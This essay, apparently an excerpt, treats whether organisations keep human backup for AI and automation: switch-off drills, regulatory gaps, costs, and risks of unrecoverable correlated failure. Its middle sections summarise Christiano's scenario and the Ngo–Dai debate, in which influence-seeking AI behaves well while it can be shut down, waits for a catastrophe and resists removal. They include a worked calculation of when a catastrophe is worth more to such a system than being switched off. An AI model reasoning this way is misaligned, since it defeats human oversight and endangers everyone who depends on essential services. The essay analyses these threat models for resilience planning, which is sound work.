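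A test of this kind switches the automation off under a realistic workload and measures four things:

- the time until staff have stable control
- output as a share of normal
- the error rate
- how long staff can keep going

A 72-hour test covers nine eight-hour shifts, so a manager cannot pass it by putting the best team on duty for an afternoon. But each organisation should choose a length that matches how long its own repairs could take. The British flight-planning software was down for about six hours, while the Ukrainian companies worked manually for months.

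In a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals uses AI to draft reports on 50 scans an hour, day and night, including 10 urgent ones. The group switches the drafts off for three days. A small safety team can still see what the AI would have written, and steps in if a radiologist misses something dangerous.

| Measure | Pass mark | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until staff are reading urgent scans within an hour | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | | |
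| Share of normal output | At least 60% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Reports with a serious error | At most 3% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Longest shift | 12 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |

The hospitals pass on the first two days and fail on the third. The long shifts suggest they have skilled radiologists but too few of them, so they should bring more people into practice before drilling the existing ones harder.

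The department also has to clear the backlog after the AI returns. The staff fall behind by 15 scans an hour on the first day, 20 on the second and 27.5 on the third, which leaves 1,500 unread. If the department can then read 60 scans an hour with AI while 50 new ones arrive each hour, it will need more than six days to catch up.

A short drill would not have revealed most of this. In four hours at 70% of normal output, the radiologists would read 140 scans. Even if their true error rate were 5%, they would have about a one-in-six chance of making four or fewer serious errors, which would meet the 3% limit.

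Switching the AI off tests only how staff handle an obvious failure. To find out whether they would notice a hidden one, the hospitals would also have to insert known errors into the AI's drafts on other days and record how many the radiologists caught, and how soon. The safety team would need to remove any errors the radiologists missed. Staff who know that a safety team is watching may take more or less care than usual, so even a good test only approximates a real failure.

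### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

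These articles require that a stop control exist and that the overseer be competent, but neither requires an organisation to switch the system off and show that its staff can carry on. The hospitals in the example could employ radiologists who are good at rejecting bad drafts and still be unable to cope without drafts.

Financial rules come closer to requiring tests of human takeover. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. Since March 2025, British banks and insurers have had to be able to keep disruption to important services within limits they set themselves, even in severe but plausible scenarios, and they must test this. Regulators want evidence that services can continue, but leave open whether people or spare computers keep them running. Spare computers are often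 the better choice, unless they share the fault that disabled the originals.

In the United States, hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, must hold two emergency exercises a year. They can choose which of their risks to rehearse, so a hospital can prepare for floods and mass casualties without ever practising a day on paper records. American airlines face the most direct requirement, because their approved training must include flying set manoeuvres by hand, such as recovering from a stall or coping with unreliable airspeed readings.

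| Rules | What an organisation has to demonstrate | What its staff might still be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that competent people can oversee and stop | The work itself, with the system off |
| EU and British financial rules | That services can continue or recover | The work by hand, if spare computers pass the test |
| Medicare emergency exercises | A response to an emergency that the hospital selects | Treating patients without electronic records |
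| American airline training | Set manoeuvres, flown by hand | Handling a fault outside the set |

A regulator could close much of the gap in the AI Act by asking for the results of a yearly test with the system switched off in the few services where a failure would soon harm people. Requiring this test for every high-risk system would waste money, since an employer whose recruitment software fails can usually wait for it to be fixed.

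### When backup costs more than it saves

Full human backup is a poor investment where failures are rare, people are slow compared with the machine, or a pause does little harm. Keeping a large team at NATS to type in flight plans would probably have been a poor investment. Some critics think the same of manual controls on the power grid. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that it would be "a step backward" to pursue them at the expense of better computer defences.

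The money should go on automatic limits for failures that do their damage within seconds. Where a pause is harmless, a safe stop can replace the backup if the owner has arranged for customers to wait. The owner might hold spare stock, or cut the number of flights or cars as soon as trouble begins.

In many services only part of the work is urgent, and a small backup can cover that part. Urgent scans make up 20% of the load in the hospital example, so even the exhausted staff on the third day could have read all of them if they had left the routine scans alone. If the routine scans can safely wait a week, the hospitals could lower their pass mark for output to perhaps 30% and employ far fewer people in reserve. Staff would still have to practise deciding which scans are urgent if the AI normally does the sorting.

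A simpler program can sometimes take over instead of a person. The 2018 version of NATS's software would have set aside the flight plan that stopped its successor. An organisation that keeps an older version ready to run, or a basic rule-based program that handles only common cases, can get most of its speed back without a large staff. It also has to maintain and test the backup, and make sure the backup does not depend on the same data feed or supplier as the main system.

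With any of these substitutes, an organisation still needs someone who can find and repair the fault. That takes far fewer people than doing the work by hand, so an organisation that gives up manual backup should usually keep its diagnosticians and give them real repairs to do. Small firms could share such a team. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) recommends this kind of mutual aid between utilities, along with help from contractors and suppliers. Sharing works as long as the firms fail at different times, so it offers much less protection if they all run the same software.

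## Could such a failure be impossible to recover from?

An electricity company can borrow repair crews from its neighbours as long as the neighbours' own systems work. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which nobody would have help to spare. He argues that as automation grows, society will reach a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

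### Christiano's argument

Training a learned system amounts to trying out many ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Christiano thought this might produce some systems that seek influence, meaning control over money, decisions or other machines. Such a system could gain influence by scoring well, so tests would not reliably screen it out. It would make itself useful as long as people could still shut it down. Some alarming incidents might occur, such as an automated company running off with the money. But if people dealt with the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one as a warning.

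In Christiano's scenario, people would hand over more and more work to machines, until they could no longer recover from a failure without them. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, because they might gain more from the disorder after a catastrophe. Christiano expected the breakdown to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would make a few systems fail. Their failures would move conditions further from what other systems were trained on, so those would fail too.

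He did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In the discussion below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

The chain of failures could also happen if the software malfunctioned in unfamiliar conditions without any system seeking influence. That would be less dangerous, partly because of timing. Suppose society is too weak to recover on 1% of days. A random malfunction has a 1% chance of falling on one of those days, while a system seeking influence can wait for one. For a real malfunction, the chance is probably higher than 1% but well short of certain, because the disaster that weakens society may also trigger the fault.

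Repair would also be easier, because broken software does not resist the engineers who fix it. Christiano thought his scenario differed from an ordinary accident mainly because it would leave people with powerful systems they probably could not remove. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), he gave two reasons why people would struggle to take work back from AI: the systems could stop them, and nobody else could do the work nearly as efficiently. The second reason applies even if the software is harmless.

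### Who would gain from a catastrophe?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they should police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day. Society might not recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

Wei Dai replied that a system might expect people to take back its influence eventually, in which case a catastrophe could be its better option. Dai also doubted that much coordination was necessary, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without a joint plan.

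Both can be right, depending on what the systems expect. Suppose a system has influence worth 10 units and a 30% chance of keeping it through a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is worth 3 units to it. If it has an 80% chance of keeping its influence in peacetime, peace is worth 8 units and it should help prevent a catastrophe. If people are about to shut it down and that chance is only 20%, peace is worth 2 units, less than a catastrophe.

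Ngo thought the outcome would depend on whether enough systems could cooperate while others opposed them. He expected this to be hard if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. He later criticised the essay as vague because Christiano had not explained how shocks that society can recover from differ from those it cannot. He also lowered his estimate of the scenario's likelihood.

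That criticism is fair, and it also applies to malfunctions. Ngo's point about incentives does not apply to them, because faulty software fails whether or not anything gains from the failure.

### How people might lose the ability to recover

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word *enfeeblement* for the danger that people gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that they could also lose practice in working out together what matters to them. That would make recovery harder, because people in an emergency have to agree on what to restore first.

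*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how people could become dependent on AI. They hand tasks to AI for convenience, which makes the world faster and more complex, so they need more AI to cope. They also have little reason to learn skills they never use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that essential infrastructure could become so entangled with AI that switching the AI off would risk collapse. Both works describe a possible future and offer little evidence of how far society has moved towards it.

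An earlier paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), suggested watching for enfeeblement by tracking abilities such as numeracy, literacy and attention span. That would be useful, but it could miss the loss of a specialised skill. For example, the accountants who forgot their tax rules would probably have passed a numeracy test.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if the machines never failed. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their labour, taxes and spending. If AI supplies the labour, they have less reason to serve people, who may then lose the influence they would need to reverse the change. In the past, a state or an economy that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because it depended on people, but one that ran on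 AI might survive.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The number of people able to step in could therefore shrink before the automation is ready. If students avoid radiology for ten years because they expect software to replace radiologists, and the software isn't good enough to do so, hospitals will have too few radiologists and no adequate substitute.

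Gradual disempowerment and a correlated failure are different dangers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A worldwide automation failure would interrupt that progress and might return some control to any survivors. But the same loss of skill worsens both dangers, and they can combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions could weaken society until a single event causes a catastrophe.

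### What would have to be true

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, a collapse that nobody can ever reverse and a permanent loss of human influence. They stress that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of any of these, and that a civilisation can recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technology. For an automation failure to leave a country unable to recover, four conditions would have to hold together:

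- Essential systems, such as electricity, water and food distribution, fail at the same time.
- The failure outlasts the stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine.
- Nobody who is independent of the failed systems can repair them or replace what they supplied.
- People need longer to relearn the work than they can wait.

Each of these conditions can make the others more likely. A long power cut stops water pumps, makes stored fuel hard to use and cuts off the engineers who might help. If essential systems have a 10% chance of failing together, and each of the other three conditions then has a 50% chance, all four hold in one case in 80. If the four were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would hold in one case in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

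Skills and stocks can substitute for each other, as comparing survival time with recovery time shows. Suppose the software that runs a country's food distribution stops for good, and people can live on 60% of normal supplies. Each skilled person trains two others every 60 days, so manual capacity triples at the end of each period. Until that capacity reaches 60% of normal, the country makes up the difference from its stocks.

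| Manual capacity at the start | Days until people can supply 60% | Stock needed, in days of normal supply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 24 |
| 6.7% | 120 | 56 |
| 2.2% | 180 | 91 |

A country with 60 days of normal supply in stock just survives if it starts at 6.7%. If it starts at 2.2%, it runs out of food around day 107, more than two months too early. If its neighbours could then send a fifth of normal supplies, it would need only 55 days of stock, so it would survive.

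In this example, even a few experts make a large difference because they can train others. Without any experts, people would have to start from manuals and experiments. The time available for recovery varies between services. People can go without drinking water for only a few days, so water stocks or skilled staff have to be in place beforehand. Skill may not be enough if equipment breaks, since large electrical transformers can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

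If one country could not recover, people elsewhere could still resettle or rebuild it. Civilisation would collapse permanently only if the four conditions held almost everywhere and the survivors could not rebuild even over generations. Park and colleagues compare dependence on AI to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects. Its genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its host took over functions the bacterium had once performed. The comparison exaggerates how permanent the loss would be, since people can relearn skills, but it fits better if the only instructions are on servers that nobody can restart.

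### What past outages can tell us

NATS, the FAA, Microsoft, Southwest Airlines and Ukraine's electricity companies restored service within hours or days, although restoring the automation in Ukraine took much longer. These recoveries are good evidence that engineers can repair large, complicated systems under pressure, even when they do not understand the fault at first.

These cases are much weaker evidence about a failure of many essential services at once, because each organisation had help from people whose own systems were working. NATS could telephone its software's manufacturer. Microsoft's engineers had electricity and could exchange thousands of messages. Hydro's customers could repeat their orders. None of these cases met the third condition, that no independent rescuer exists, so we would learn little from even many more like them about what happens when it holds.

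Past survival is also weak evidence that society could recover from such a failure, because if one had already destroyed civilisation, nobody would be here to count it. The better reason to think society could recover today is that many people still do essential work by hand and most countries could get help from others, though both of these could change.

### Automation that needs no rescue

The loss of human backup would not matter only if automation had a very low failure rate. An unrecoverable failure with a one-in-10,000 chance each year would have about a 1% chance of happening within a century. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, just as it cannot for critical airliner software.

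Mathematical proof can cover far more cases than testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Work like this had previously taken experts years.

Claude began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical specification and proved that the program would not crash on any input the specification allowed. According to RBC-Ukraine, the proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that testers had missed for years, fixed them and proved the corrected versions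 safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that ordinary tests would be unlikely to try.

This is progress on failures outside the tested range, but a proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions that someone has specified. The Anthropic proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated version of one kind of computer. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz points out that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

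The British flight-planning software was designed to shut down in the situation it met, so a proof that it could never crash from a memory error would not have prevented the failure. The specification would also have had to require the software to set aside any plan it could not process and continue with the rest. Specifications are harder to write for learned systems, because nobody can define exactly what a tumour looks like on a scan. Engineers can still prove that the software around the model enforces certain rules, such as a limit on the dose that a medical device can give.

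If it becomes easy to prove that software meets its specification, many ordinary software failures should become much rarer. But if every power company used the same verified program, an omission in its specification could affect them all at once.

### Rescue by other AI systems

Other AI systems might repair the failed system faster than people could. Claude's repairs to the libraries are a small example. During an outage, an AI system could read thousands of log files and test several explanations at once, which might have shortened the three hours Microsoft needed to understand its overload.

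Carl Shulman made a broader version of this argument in the discussion of Christiano's essay. He thought that people who still had AI mostly on their side would use it to build better AI and reverse much of the damage, but that they would eventually lose almost all control if they had lost the power to do that. He also imagined AI systems taking over some countries while other countries kept control of their AI systems. If AI systems malfunctioned instead, a country whose AI still worked could help the rest.

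The rescuer has to be independent of the failure. An AI repair service that works 99.9% of the time could still be unavailable in half of all emergencies if half of them begin in the data centres or power lines it uses. It might also misdiagnose the fault, since leading models from different companies share many of their errors. Christiano argued that a system for suppressing influence-seeking AI has to understand more than that AI does, and that if people automate the system with similar AI, it may start to seek influence too.

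AI rescue could work well for malfunctions if its owner tests it in advance. The rescuing system should run on its own computers and power supply, have its own copies of the manuals and start without an internet connection. Some repairs also have to be done by hand, as in Ukraine, where crews had to drive to the substations. Until robots can do this work reliably, AI can reduce the number of experts a country needs but cannot replace the crews.

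### The calculator precedent

People have lost manual skills before without obvious harm. Few adults now do long division by hand, and most would be worse off if they had spent years practising arithmetic that a cheap calculator does perfectly.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves people to decide what to calculate, while AI can increasingly do both. This matters because someone who understands the problem can usually find another way to solve it.

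Calculators are also safe to depend on because there are many of them, they work without a network, and a broken one does not break the others. An accountant whose calculator fails can borrow one. Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to modern AI because millions of drivers depend on the same few sets of satellites, but a driver who loses the signal can still follow road signs.

The calculator precedent therefore supports giving up a skill when the replacements are cheap, plentiful and fail independently of one another. Some AI could meet that description. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computer could still use it during a worldwide outage, though any fault in the model would affect every other clinic using it. A clinic that sends every scan to one remote service would lose its AI if that service failed, a risk that calculator users don't face.

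### Slow institutions

Society may also adopt AI slowly enough to keep control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what the technology can do. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to run them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

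This makes a sudden, universal dependence on AI less likely, and the delay gives organisations time to discover which skills they need to keep. But delay alone will not protect those skills. The accounting firm lost its expertise over seven uneventful years. If careers in a profession last 40 years and it stops recruiting today, the loss will be too gradual for any single year to look like a crisis, but about half its experts will be left in 20 years and none in 40.

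Industries also adopt AI at different speeds. AI already writes most of Google's new code, because a draft program seems much less dangerous than a driverless lorry or a new drug. That software can end up in systems that hospitals and power companies need, so cautious industries may come to depend on AI before they have decided to adopt it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that competition pressures cautious firms, since those that keep people involved may lose customers to those that don't.

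Kapoor and colleagues think society needs serious institutional reform and a broad set of defences even if adoption is slow. They call resilience, the ability of society to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. This puts them closer to Christiano than their general outlook suggests, because he thought people could withstand a correlated failure only through a large and possibly expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. He and Kapoor's group disagree mainly about how much time there is to make that effort. Stocks of essential goods, hand-operated equipment and a core of practised staff would be useful on either view, since they also help in ordinary floods, cyberattacks and power cuts.
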